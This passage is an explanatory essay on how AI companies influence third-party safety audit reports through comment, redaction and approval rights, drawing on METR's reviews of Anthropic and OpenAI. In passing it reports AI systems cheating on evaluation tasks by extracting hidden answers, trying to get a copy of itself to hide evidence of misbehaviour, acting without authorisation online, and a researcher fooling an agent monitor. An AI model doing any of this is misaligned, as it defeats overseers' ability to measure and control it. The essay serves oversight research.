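# Who controls the audit report? Drafting, redaction and auditor independence in third-party audits of AI safety

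## What a third-party audit report is and where a company can influence it

In a third-party audit of AI safety, an outside body examines the safety claims or practices of an AI company (the "audited organisation", or "the company"), and the audit ends in a report. Auditors often examine a safety evaluation, which is a harm-related test of what an AI model can do, tends to do, or cannot do once safeguards are in place. For example, an evaluation might measure how much a model helps a novice who wants to make a biological weapon, or how often monitoring software detects an AI agent breaking the rules.

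Companies run these tests themselves, and they know their own systems better than any outsider. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), acknowledges that internal testing is the more mature practice. It still considers internal testing unlikely to be enough, because companies may judge themselves leniently and the public has little reason to trust the results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a conflict of interest, in which the company that decides whether a model is too risky to release is also racing to release it, and its safety team can come under pressure to narrow the tests or sign off early. The paper also identifies groupthink as a problem.

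Outside testing has found real faults. Brundage and colleagues report that British and American government testers found safety problems in unreleased models, and that the developers fixed them before release. OpenAI credits the same two governments' testers with concrete improvements to its systems in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*.

Public disclosure cannot replace auditors, because many of the relevant details are legitimately secret (a full account of how a safeguard works helps people who want to beat it) and the rest take expertise to interpret. An auditor examines non-public material and reaches a conclusion that outsiders can use. Outsiders cannot check the evidence, so they have to rely on the auditor's wording. The company has a fair reason to want to read that wording first, because the evidence contains its secrets. Drafting control is any power the company then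 has over the wording, emphasis, content or timing of the report.

A small number of organizations do this work. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. It is funded mainly by donations and takes no money from AI companies, though they give it substantial free access to their models. Apollo Research tests for scheming, where a model pursues hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. Government testers include the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose ten members include both countries and the European Union, calls third-party evaluators crucial to trusted adoption of AI. On the commercial side, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*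 (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites Irregular, which measures models' hacking ability, and the ISO and SOC 2 certificates that companies obtain for their information security.

### Four jobs that share a name

The most familiar activity that people call an audit is testing a model, which the auditor often gets access to before release. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for leading developers, distinguishes re-running the developer's own tests to check the results from investigating the same question with methods the auditor chose.

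Reviewing a company's own risk report is desk work by comparison. The auditor checks whether the evidence supports the company's argument that its model is safe enough. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4.6 automating scientific research was very low, based mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and the lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic's conclusion, but largely because of METR's own test results and the model's months of uneventful public use. It calls the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate.

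A reviewer who works from documents learns what the designers of a safeguard intended, which may differ from what runs. A third job is therefore to examine practices across the whole company. Gomez and colleagues divide these practices into the systems around a model (who can access it, what the logs record, how staff respond to an incident) and the governance above it (who can stop a release, and who can overrule them). In December 2025 they found little evidence that outside checks covered these areas. METR has since attempted such checks. Its *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study for which it got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. One METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic attacking the software that monitors AI agents, and disabled or fooled it with modest effort.

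The remaining job is to investigate an incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), for example, followed a hack of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Here, most of the facts are in logs that the company holds.

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a safety research group, finds it odd that people group producing new facts with judging someone else's evidence, because the two seem to take very different skills. A company can also influence them in different ways. A test result is a number, and another tester may be able to repeat the measurement once the model is public. A judgement such as "inadequate" can be softened to "limited" without anybody outside noticing, and nobody can rerun an incident to check a report about it. Brundage and colleagues would reserve the term "frontier AI auditing" for something stricter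 than most of this work, with deep access to non-public information and relevant standards to check against, and they wrote that it did not yet exist at the end of 2025. The looser usage is probably too common to change.

### One audit, stage by stage

METR's review of the Anthropic report is a convenient one to follow, because METR published the dates.

An audit starts with choosing the auditor, and for now the company usually does that. Brundage and colleagues found that participation was voluntary and that the terms were generally set in one-off, confidential contracts. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI says that it offers all its outside assessors compensation, as payment or as free use of its models, that some decline it, and that no payment depends on the results. That promise removes the most direct pressure, but an auditor who wants to be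 invited back still has a reason to please the company.

Then the two sides agree on the scope: the questions, dates, systems and documents that the auditor may examine. A company can try to exclude a question if it dislikes where the answer might lead, so that the auditor reports no finding on it. METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's report on automated research but none of the material on chemical and biological weapons. METR says it lacks expertise in those weapons, which is a legitimate reason for the limit, but a reader who sees "independently reviewed" could easily miss that the review covered only part of the report. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to adjust the scope during the audit, because some problems only become visible partway through.

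On March 6, 2026, Anthropic gave a small METR team a non-public document with some of the evidence behind the report, and the team could question Anthropic staff in a shared chat channel. At this stage, a company can influence the audit by choosing which model version, records and people the auditor has access to. Most evaluators get only the access an ordinary user has, but OpenAI let some outside testers of GPT-5 use versions with fewer safeguards, and let several groups read the model's raw reasoning, where a tester might catch it underperforming on purpose. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to share only the minimum information necessary, which is sensible for security but limits what an auditor can conclude. In the Anthropic survey, five of the 16 employees at first gave answers that implied more risk, and Anthropic went back to them to clarify. METR saw only summaries of those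 exchanges, so it could report little more than that it had no reason to suspect strong pressure on the five.

METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on March 25 and a full draft on April 14. Sharing a draft lets the company point out mistakes, but it also gives the company time to act on a finding before anyone else reads it. Anthropic had written that none of the participants believed the model met the danger threshold. METR learned that one participant had never directly answered the question, and rated this a significant issue. Because METR expected Anthropic to correct the sentence, it dropped the point from its updated review and recorded the removal in an appendix. Without the appendix, the review would have shown readers fewer problems than METR first found.

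Redactions come after the comments. Anthropic made none, but METR published its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 with some. Lucas Sato of METR said publicly that METR had redacted details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. Sato said none of these redactions affected the conclusions.

A company can limit a report's effect by controlling when it is published, even if the text is unchanged. A warning that appears a month after a model's release cannot change the decision to release it. In contract excerpts that OpenAI has published, the outputs of a model that is not yet on general release count as confidential, so an auditor's freedom to publish depends partly on the company's launch date.

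Someone also decides who reads the unredacted report. Brundage and colleagues would send it to the company's board and relevant executives, and in some cases to regulators, while the public gets a summary that the auditor has attested is fair. If management alone decides who receives the report, the company's directors might never see the most serious findings.

The company may be able to withdraw at any of these points. If it can withdraw before publication without the public finding out, it has a silent exit. Anthropic gave up that option for this review by letting METR say publicly throughout that the work was under way.

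### Comment, redaction and approval

Three contractual rights govern the later stages. A *comment right* lets the company see a draft and respond, but the auditor decides what to change. A *redaction right* lets the company remove specified non-public information but not change the text in any other way. An *approval right* means the auditor cannot publish the report without the company's agreement.

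Suppose an auditor has written: "The monitor missed 4 of 10 test cases." (The finding is invented.)

| Right | What the company can do | What readers may see |
|---|---|---|
| Comment | Object that two of the four missed cases involved an old version of the monitor, or ask for a gentler verb | Whatever the auditor decides, perhaps the same sentence with a note about the two cases |
| Redaction | Black out the figures, if the contract lists them as non-public | "The monitor missed [redacted] test cases." |
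| Approval | Withhold consent until the sentence is one it likes, or withhold it for good | "The monitor caught most test cases," or no report |

A company with the right to approve an audit report can influence it without asking for anything false. Suppose a draft says that a monitor missed 4 of 10 test cases, and the company asks the auditor to write "the monitor caught most test cases" instead. The new wording is true, and the company's influence is very hard to detect from outside. If the company redacted "4 of 10" instead, readers could see that something had been removed, provided that the auditor marked the redaction. The auditor can also publish a redaction summary statement, which says whether the company removed anything important to the auditor's conclusions. In this case, an honest auditor would have to say that it did.

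How much control a redaction right gives the company depends heavily on what counts as "specified" information. OpenAI's published excerpts define confidential information to include the auditor's own work product. If a redaction clause used that definition, the company could black out the whole sentence about the monitor and every other finding. The excerpts go beyond redaction and give OpenAI a right of approval. Auditors must submit their work for "review and approval in writing prior to any publication", although OpenAI describes the purpose as protecting confidentiality and factual accuracy.

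A contract can also give a company more than one of these rights. Anthropic could redact sensitive information from METR's review and, because the process was still a pilot, could also veto publication in general. Anthropic used neither right. METR says it aims to limit such agreements to redactions in future.

### Independence in fact and in appearance

Accountants distinguish independence in fact, meaning that the auditor's judgement is unbiased, from independence in appearance, meaning that a reasonable outsider would believe it is unbiased. An auditor can have one without the other. METR wrote its updated review while Anthropic held a veto, yet the review contained four significant criticisms of Anthropic's reasoning and three minor ones. This is decent evidence that METR's judgement was its own. An outsider who knew about the veto could still wonder whether a harsher review would have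 been published, and METR cannot prove that it would have been.

An auditor can also look independent when it is not. One that takes no fee and owns no shares in the company may still soften a verdict to keep its access, perhaps without noticing. Brundage and colleagues recommend public registers of auditors' affiliations and financial stakes, which would expose some conflicts but not this one. Editorial independence, where the auditor alone decides the report's conclusions and wording, helps with both problems up to a point, because the company loses its most direct way to influence the text and outsiders can know that it has. The company still chooses the auditor, the scope of the audit and how much access to give.

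People disagree about how much control a company can have over the drafting of an audit report if outsiders are to trust it. The view most favourable to companies is that the company should review and approve the report before publication, because it could reveal company secrets and the auditor might have made mistakes. A middle position would let the company redact specified non-public information and leave every other decision about the text to the auditor. The strictest view is that the company should have no control over the report.

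## The case for company review and approval before publication

In its November 2025 policy on external testing, OpenAI defends its right to approve testers' reports as part of the confidentiality that lets it show them non-public information. It lists METR's evaluation of GPT-5 among the reports it reviewed before publication.

OpenAI's right to approve publication is limited. Testers may still use their results in non-commercial research, and in one of the contract excerpts confidentiality lapses after two years for everything except trade secrets. OpenAI also told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on their safety practices, that anyone who tests a released model independently may publish without asking. OpenAI therefore claims control only over what testers learned through pre-release access, which is a defensible limit.

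In its August 2025 report on third-party assessments, the Frontier Model Forum asked that assessors sign confidentiality agreements, follow strict rules for handling data and protect the company's training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). But it also listed "independence of judgment" among the marks of a good assessment, and it never asked for approval of an assessor's conclusions. Anyone defending a company's power to approve those conclusions has to argue from the reasons companies have for reading drafts, and most of those reasons support a weaker power than approval.

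### Details that would help attackers

Before OpenAI released GPT-5, an outside group, FAR.AI, spent 80 hours attacking the safeguards meant to stop the model from helping with biological weapons. It found several partial weaknesses and one general technique that got past some layers of defence. OpenAI said in the GPT-5 system card (the document on tests and safeguards published with a model) that it was still working on some of these weaknesses and would strengthen the system after release. FAR.AI therefore knew about unfixed weaknesses in a product that was about to reach the public.

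If FAR.AI had published its technique that week, attackers would have had a head start, and nobody can unpublish a report. A right to comment seems too weak here, because the auditor might misjudge what is dangerous. The company knows the rest of the defence and may see that a harmless-looking detail completes an attack, so it needs to be able to remove that detail even if the auditor objects.

A company can redact the method of an attack without removing the finding. In its own system card, OpenAI reports that FAR.AI beat part of the defence and how long the attempt took, but not how FAR.AI did it.

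The case is harder when the finding itself is dangerous. If an auditor concludes that the biological safeguards on a public model barely work, publishing that conclusion alone would encourage attackers to try to bypass them, and the company could reasonably want to withhold it until it has fixed the fault. Software security researchers often give vendors time to fix a flaw before they publish. For this purpose the company needs a delay with an end date, whereas an approval right would also let it suppress the finding after the fix.

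### Trade secrets

METR's November 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max forecast how capable OpenAI's models could become within six months if progress stayed on trend. METR needed to know whether its assumptions were reasonable, but OpenAI's plans would be valuable to a competitor. The published table of OpenAI's assurances records only that OpenAI shared confidential information related to those assumptions. Readers can see that the forecast relies partly on information they cannot check, without learning what that information is.

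The worry about competitors is greater because there are so few auditors. Brundage and colleagues note that information can pass between AI companies that use the same auditor. A company reviewing a draft might spot a phrase that looks innocuous to the auditor but would reveal something to a rival.

All of this supports giving the company a right to redact, provided that it removes only real secrets. OpenAI's contract excerpts also make the terms of the agreement confidential. On a plain reading, a tester would need OpenAI's permission to tell readers that OpenAI had to approve the report. That fact seems unlikely to help a competitor, and readers need it to decide how far to trust the report.

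### Mistakes by auditors with little time

METR had about two weeks for the Codex-Max evaluation. OpenAI gave it a version of the model on November 7 and confirmed on November 11 that this was the final version. The next day, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected that version and said METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR collected new results and sent OpenAI a draft on November 14. Without the warning, METR could easily have published results from a faulty model.

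Companies have other reasons to check an auditor's work. The Frontier Model Forum points out that assessors' methods vary in quality and that the field lacks technical standards for the tests. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that its models had acted on the public internet without authorisation during cyber tests by two outside partners, partly because of how the partners had set up the tests.

A right to comment on the draft deals with most mistakes, because an auditor who learns of a bug wants to fix it. Approval only makes a difference if the auditor hears the objection and still disagrees, and by then the dispute is often about judgement. METR (2026) faced a question of judgement when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR measures a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task (in human working time) at which the model succeeds half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tasks more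 than any public model METR had tested with the same setup, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those attempts, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR published all three figures and said that none was a robust measurement.

OpenAI might have had good arguments for one of these figures, and METR should have listened to them. But if OpenAI had the power to settle the question, readers would learn only which number OpenAI preferred. Accuracy is a reason to hear the company's arguments. It would justify letting the company decide only if the company were the more reliable judge of its own model's risks, and third-party audits exist because outsiders doubt that it is.

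### Legal duties

A company may hold information that it is not free to disclose. Brundage and colleagues mention privacy law, which limits access to some datasets, and export controls, which can stop foreign nationals from seeing certain material. Law or custom often protects model outputs on subjects such as nuclear technology. A company's lawyers are likely to know these rules better than a small team of AI researchers does, and the company may be held responsible if the report discloses restricted material.

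The lawyers therefore have good reason to read a draft and strike things out. But these rules protect particular data and technical content. An auditor can call a company's evidence inadequate without breaking an export control, and if the supporting paragraph would break one, the company can redact that paragraph.

### Staff who speak more freely in confidence

Auditors learn more when employees trust them to keep information confidential. Neither OpenAI nor the Forum makes this argument, but METR makes a similar one about technical details, which it thinks developers should be able to share with outsiders who will not pass them on. In the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, OpenAI told METR about internal incidents that METR could not have found by testing the model from outside, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour.

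An engineer who thinks that a monitor is badly built will presumably also be franker if the report leaves out names and identifying details. The auditor can meet this need by promising confidentiality, with redaction as a backup.

Requiring management approval could easily make engineers less frank with the auditor. Managers who read the draft may work out who talked, and an engineer who wants a problem known has less reason to describe it if managers can delete the description. A veto would instead make the managers more candid, because they could show the auditor everything knowing that nothing embarrassing would get out. That is a sensible way to hire a consultant, but it defeats much of the purpose of a public audit, because the public might learn less even though the auditor would learn more.

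### METR's evaluation of GPT-5

METR's August 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 is a good test of these arguments, because METR benefited a lot from confidential access and disclosed what it had agreed to.

METR spent three weeks on the evaluation and tentatively concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, to significantly mislead or sabotage its developers, or to survive and copy itself outside human control. METR expected these conclusions to hold for somewhat better models. Part of the evidence was GPT-5's 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 15 minutes, up from 1 hour 30 minutes for OpenAI's earlier model o3.

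A measurement like that means little if the model is hiding its abilities. METR therefore gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of questions about things METR could not observe. According to the system card's summary of the answers, OpenAI said, among other things, that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities, that training had put no direct pressure on the model to disguise its reasoning, and that it knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's core results. In its progress report for that summer, METR said the answers had made it more confident that its results were not misleading. The system card describes METR's confidence as much higher than in its previous pre-release evaluations.

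Under the terms for GPT-5 recorded by the Future of Life Institute (2025), METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its pre-release results. OpenAI also had the final say on how its system card described testers' work, though it let them check its summaries for factual accuracy. Other developers described different terms. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, for example, said its testers could publish after release without approval, but the tester it named belongs to a Chinese ministry, whose publications a company would probably struggle to block anyway.

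METR included a "Note on independence" in its GPT-5 report and later ones. In the November 2025 version, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams "required review and approval of this post". METR described in a footnote an informal understanding that OpenAI would check for confidential material but not approve conclusions about safety or risk. METR said it had not changed its conclusions, takeaways or tone because of the review, but that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information.

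The contract gave OpenAI an approval right, but the informal understanding reduced it to something like a redaction right. The difference mattered a great deal for GPT-5, because METR's main conclusions drew on the checklist. The communications team's involvement is also a little odd for a confidentiality check, since lawyers and engineers can identify secrets and communications staff mostly manage the company's image. The team may simply have been coordinating the launch.

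The redactions that Sato later listed fit the informal understanding fairly well. Details of the checklist are the kind of thing a company shares in confidence, and a competitor might learn something from long extracts of the model's reasoning. The third item, context about an interim report that METR gave OpenAI on August 1, is harder to classify. It could contain a secret, but it could also bear on what METR told OpenAI before the release. Outsiders must rely on METR's statement that it did not matter, although METR had little reason to volunteer the list if it was hiding something.

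Sato defended the review as reasonable for a public document that METR did not intend "as a robust formal oversight artifact". METR likewise warned readers in its notes not to treat the evaluations as accountability they can rely on. It also wanted to try out outside evaluation without the friction of a formal oversight relationship. Probably the best argument for accepting an approval right is that a veto does limited damage if nobody relies on the report as oversight, and both sides learn how to do the work.

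But people do rely on these reports. OpenAI's policy says that outside assessments help validate its safety claims. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because of its external testing. The approval terms also stayed the same from November 2025, when METR's note called the work "this pilot", to June 2026, when the note called it "this evaluation". They changed only with the August 2026 investigation of OpenAI's agents, in which, as Redwood Research describes it, OpenAI could redact non-public information but had no general veto.

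METR's experience is some evidence that OpenAI used its power with restraint, but this evidence is weaker than it looks because OpenAI allowed every published report it can cite. If OpenAI had blocked another tester's conclusions, the contract would probably have stopped the tester from saying so.

### When the conclusion is itself a secret

One argument does reach the conclusions. Sometimes an auditor cannot state a conclusion without giving away the information behind it.

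METR's forecast in the Codex-Max report could have revealed confidential information through its conclusion alone. METR expected OpenAI's models to stay below a time horizon of 20 hours for the next six months, and confidential information from OpenAI supported that limit. If the information had instead pointed to a large jump, and METR had written that it no longer trusted the limit, competitors could have guessed that OpenAI had made a breakthrough, even with every supporting detail redacted. OpenAI would then have had an ordinary commercial reason to remove the conclusion.

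The forecast would also have been the conclusion the public most needed to see. Under an approval right, OpenAI could have withheld the whole report, or agreed to a version without the forecast, and nobody outside would have known to ask about it. With a redaction right and an honest redaction summary statement, readers would at least have learned that something important had been removed. Redaction would have protected the company's secret almost as well, so even this case does not require an approval right.

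The remaining argument for a company veto over publication is practical: companies would refuse auditors access without one. If that is true, auditors may have a reason to accept a veto, but it would not make the resulting report more trustworthy.

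## The case for letting the company redact but not edit

Most reasons for requiring the company's approval are reasons to keep particular facts unpublished. On the middle view, the company may therefore remove non-public facts from the auditor's report if it gives a reason for each removal. The auditor hears the company's comments and decides everything else, including every conclusion.

Letting the company redact the report but not edit it leaves each decision with the side likely to make it better. The company knows which details are dangerous, and the auditor has less at stake in whether the evidence is judged good enough. Readers can also take marked redactions into account, which they can't do when a verdict has been softened without their knowledge.

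SecureBio, which tests whether AI models could help someone make a biological weapon, has published terms that nearly match this view. Developers see its reports before publication and can point out confidential business information, but they have "no authority to redact our results to conceal performance or unfavorable findings". SecureBio makes the redactions itself, so it can presumably refuse a request that looks like a pretext, and it tells readers whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions. It also chooses to withhold details that could help someone build a weapon, so the auditor and the company often want the same thing on that subject. SecureBio's terms expand on AEF-1, a standard it wrote with other evaluation organizations in the AI Evaluator Forum.

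### Independence and the four assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues reached much the same conclusion in January 2026, partly by looking at how financial auditing and aviation safety work. Three of the coauthors work at METR, so METR and the paper are not two independent sources.

Their principles on independence cover much more than control of the text. Auditors should be free from commercial and political influence, hold no direct financial stake in the company, and be paid the same whatever they find. They should also choose their own methods and decide what counts as success or failure, because an auditor who can only check the company's chosen tests has given up much of its independence before drafting begins.

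The company gets designated opportunities to correct factual errors, supply missing context and respond to preliminary conclusions. If the two sides cannot agree on what to redact, Brundage and colleagues would send the dispute to arbitration. The company would then lose the final say on redactions, which it kept under METR's agreements in early 2026. The paper's proposal for an attested public summary is more lenient than METR's practice. If the company writes the summary, an auditor might attest to wording that the auditor itself would never have chosen.

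Editorial independence does not show how much the auditor knew. An auditor could have complete control of the text but have worked for only three weeks and taken most of the company's statements on trust. The paper therefore proposes that auditors state one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in every report, to show how confident they can be in their conclusions.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor works from | What the auditor could still miss |
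|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | The ability to query several versions of one system, a little non-public information, and the company's own statements | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months | Some access to the inner workings of key systems, internal records, interviews across several departments | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, sophisticated fraud |
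| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | Full access to all models, and authority to examine any system or decision | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimate that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and AAL-2 $1 million or more, but call these figures very uncertain. They consider AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible for now. They count METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report among the first AAL-1 audits, which seems slightly inconsistent with their statement that frontier AI auditing did not yet exist.

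The right to redact matters more at higher levels because an auditor with deeper access learns more secrets. A company that opens its training records and lets auditors interview its staff has more to lose from a careless sentence than one that only provides a login. Redactions are also easier to check at higher levels. At AAL-3, an oversight body would receive the unredacted report and could inspect the audit itself. AAL-1 includes no such body, so the public has only the auditor's word that the missing passages did not matter.

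### How METR judged Anthropic's redactions

METR has tried to make its judgments about redactions more credible by publishing its reasoning. In August 2025, Anthropic sent METR a draft report arguing that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR received both the full text and the version Anthropic planned to publish, and Anthropic asked it to comment publicly on the difference.

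METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) considers what kind of information Anthropic redacted, whether METR agreed with Anthropic's stated reasons, whether the redactions struck a reasonable balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether any of them bore on METR's disagreements with the report. METR found the redactions fairly small and justified on balance. It also confirmed that Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred, which gave readers some assurance that Anthropic had not silently cut anything else.

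Anthropic had also redacted information about how it ruled out a dramatic jump in ability between Opus 4 and an earlier model. METR recommended that Anthropic at least summarise this information, because METR's own view of the model depended on it. The final report says that Anthropic gave METR an estimate of the increase in computing power used for training, but omits the estimate. METR thought that was the right outcome.

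These were redactions to Anthropic's own report, which Anthropic was entitled to write as it liked. But an auditor could apply the same four criteria to a company's redactions to the auditor's report, and publish the results.

In March 2026 METR repeated the exercise for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers five redactions. Anthropic said it made four of them to protect intellectual property. METR found that one of the four contained no intellectual property, although it was commercially sensitive. METR also thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside, but the decision was Anthropic's.

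Somebody has to check the company's stated reasons for its redactions, though the work is fussy. Otherwise, the company can label an embarrassing passage "intellectual property" and expect readers to accept it.

A company can also keep a fact from the public without redacting it, by leaving it out of the report and telling the auditor privately. In the March review, METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have published what it had shared in correspondence. The May 2026 review of Anthropic's report on automated research has the same limit. METR notes there that Anthropic did not ask it to comment on specific redactions, but that Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal test suites.

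Anthropic's effect on METR's own text was small. During Anthropic's check of the March review before publication, METR reworded one minor criticism to reveal less about how Opus 4.6 differed from its predecessor in scale and training. METR calls this a redaction, but it is closer to an edit, because a reworded sentence leaves no gap for readers to notice. Readers know about the change only because METR described it in an appendix. The change seems tolerable here, since METR chose the new words and said that none of its major conclusions depended on the missing information.

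### Reviewing the same report twice

An auditor's criticisms can also disappear before publication because the company fixes the faults. According to METR (2025), both Anthropic's pilot report and METR's review of it went through several revisions. Some of these clearly improved Anthropic's report. Anthropic had first told METR that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to hide its motives. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

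The revisions also make METR's review harder to interpret. An earlier version listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the published version lists 3 and 9. METR says that Anthropic had addressed many of the earlier points and that some of the published issues were new, so readers cannot tell how many of the original 23 remain or what the others were. Anthropic may well have fixed all the missing ones, but the published review would look the same if METR had dropped a few because it was tired of arguing.

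METR responded in March 2026 by publishing two reviews, one of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report as METR received it on February 11 and one of the version Anthropic had revised by March 3. An appendix to the later review lists the issues METR had removed: two significant, six minor, and one already settled in private correspondence. For example, METR had originally objected that Anthropic never clearly stated which abilities a model would need for sabotage, ideally in a testable form. Two of the minor issues were only that Anthropic had not explained the reasoning behind a sentence.

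Readers of both reviews can see how good Anthropic's reasoning was before METR criticised it and how much it improved afterwards. The earlier version is probably the better guide to what Anthropic would write without an outside reviewer. METR (2026) recommends reading the review of that version, which is the harsher of the two.

The two published reviews assess different versions of Anthropic's report, so comparing them would not reveal whether METR toned down its first review after sending Anthropic a draft. METR sent that draft on February 25 and submitted both reviews for Anthropic's publication check on March 4.

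METR partly fills this gap by labelling issues that it dropped after Anthropic gave it private information. For instance, it had wanted more analysis of why Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models did. Anthropic explained the cause in correspondence, and METR withdrew the criticism but left a note of it in the review. Readers learn that METR changed its mind because of evidence they cannot see, which is about as much as they can expect if the evidence is truly confidential.

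Private correspondence did not always help Anthropic. Anthropic told METR that its experiment on whether the model could carry out a suspicious task unnoticed had methodological problems, and that the model had probably scored lower than reported. METR published this and added that it was now slightly more inclined to expect uncaught problems in Anthropic's other experiments. A company with the power to edit would have been tempted to keep the reassuring news about the score and cut the rest.

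In May 2026 METR published another pair of reviews, on the section of Anthropic's February risk report about automated research. In both, METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found it inadequately supported. The summary of the original review (METR, 2026) makes both points in one sentence, so if Anthropic had been able to edit the review, it could have turned that sentence into an endorsement by cutting the second half. METR wrote that without evidence from outside the report, it would probably have asked for much more information. If the answers had been unsatisfactory, it would have rated some of the problems "critical", a grade it reserves for faults serious enough to make it significantly disagree with a report's main conclusion.

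The May pair is weaker than the March pair in one way. In March, METR had Anthropic's revised text, but in May it wrote the updated review before Anthropic had corrected its account of the staff survey. METR finds no problem in that review with how Anthropic presented its evidence, so someone who read only that review would credit Anthropic with a correction it had not yet made. METR again recommends the original review, and it promised to publish a further one if Anthropic's changes differed from what it expected in a way that affected METR's opinions.

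### A report that four companies could not veto

METR's contracts with Anthropic moved slowly towards allowing only redaction. In October 2025, a nondisclosure agreement gave Anthropic the right to review METR's text before publication. METR informally understood with Anthropic, as it did with OpenAI, that the review was meant to catch confidential material, and Anthropic made no changes. By March 2026, METR could state more precisely that Anthropic's control was mainly for redaction and that METR could tell readers if anything was redacted. But Anthropic still held its general veto over both pairs of reviews, so neither pair shows what would happen if an auditor's conclusion threatened a product launch.

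METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, was produced on better terms. It examines internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and the risk that AI agents inside a developer could start running without human knowledge or permission. Each company also gave METR a wide range of non-public information, including how it used and monitored AI, but none had the right to approve the public report.

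METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. A week before the planned publication date, METR sent all four companies a draft, explicitly as a courtesy and not for approval. After they commented, METR made minor edits for accuracy and added some information.

The order of these steps protects the auditor. Because the companies cleared the facts before METR wrote the public text, it was harder for them to use their approval of a fact to influence how METR wrote about it. A week is also long enough to catch a mistake but rather short for a campaign to change a conclusion. Having four companies may have helped. If each had held a veto, any one of them could have blocked a report about the other three, and that power over competitors would have been hard to defend.

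METR used its freedom to conclude that agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small unauthorised deployments, but could not have made those deployments highly robust. A communications team would probably have wanted to soften that conclusion.

A month later, OpenAI kept its approval right for the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, which METR attributed to the sensitivity of what OpenAI had shared. But sensitivity alone does not explain the difference, because that material included updated answers to key parts of the Frontier Risk Report questionnaire, and OpenAI had no approval right over that report. One possible explanation is that OpenAI had already cleared each disclosure in the earlier project, and could have made a silent exit before doing so. OpenAI may also just have used its standard contract. Either way, a company that accepts the middle view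 for one report may not accept it for the next.

METR acknowledges that the better terms had limits. The companies could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR set itself a relatively high bar for objecting. Its redaction summary statement covers only removals important to its conclusions, so readers were not told when some interesting supporting details were removed. METR also left out some unflattering claims when they were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to our core assessment", and tried not to invite conspicuous comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. METR says its need for good working relationships with the companies affected the project's design and smaller decisions along the way.

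Some of this is ordinary good editing, since a careful author would cut any irrelevant claim that the evidence does not firmly support. But it is worrying that METR describes applying this test to unflattering claims and does not say whether it was equally strict with flattering ones. The missing comparisons are probably a greater loss, because a regulator or a large customer might reasonably want to know which of the four companies had the weakest safeguards.

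METR stands by its conclusions, and readers can at least take these choices into account because METR disclosed them. It wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and to the public. Such standards would help with redactions, since METR would no longer have to decide how hard to push against each one. They would help less with the unflattering claims, because METR left those out itself and no company needed the power to remove them.

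## The case for giving the company no control over the report

No company could veto METR's report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but METR still left out some unflattering claims. On the strictest view, this is what happens when an auditor depends on the company it audits. The company may answer questions and point out errors, but it should have no say over what the auditor examines, writes or publishes.

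This argument does not depend on anyone lying. Suppose a company lets an auditor read one week of an AI agent's logs, and the auditor correctly reports that the agent broke the rules three times. If the company picked that week because it had fewer violations than usual, readers will underestimate how often the agent misbehaves, even though every sentence in the report is true.

Critics of METR's August 2026 investigation of OpenAI's agents made much the same argument, which runs as follows:

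1. The company controls the scope of the audit and whether the auditor gets access again.
2. The auditor knows this, and it affects the auditor's choices.
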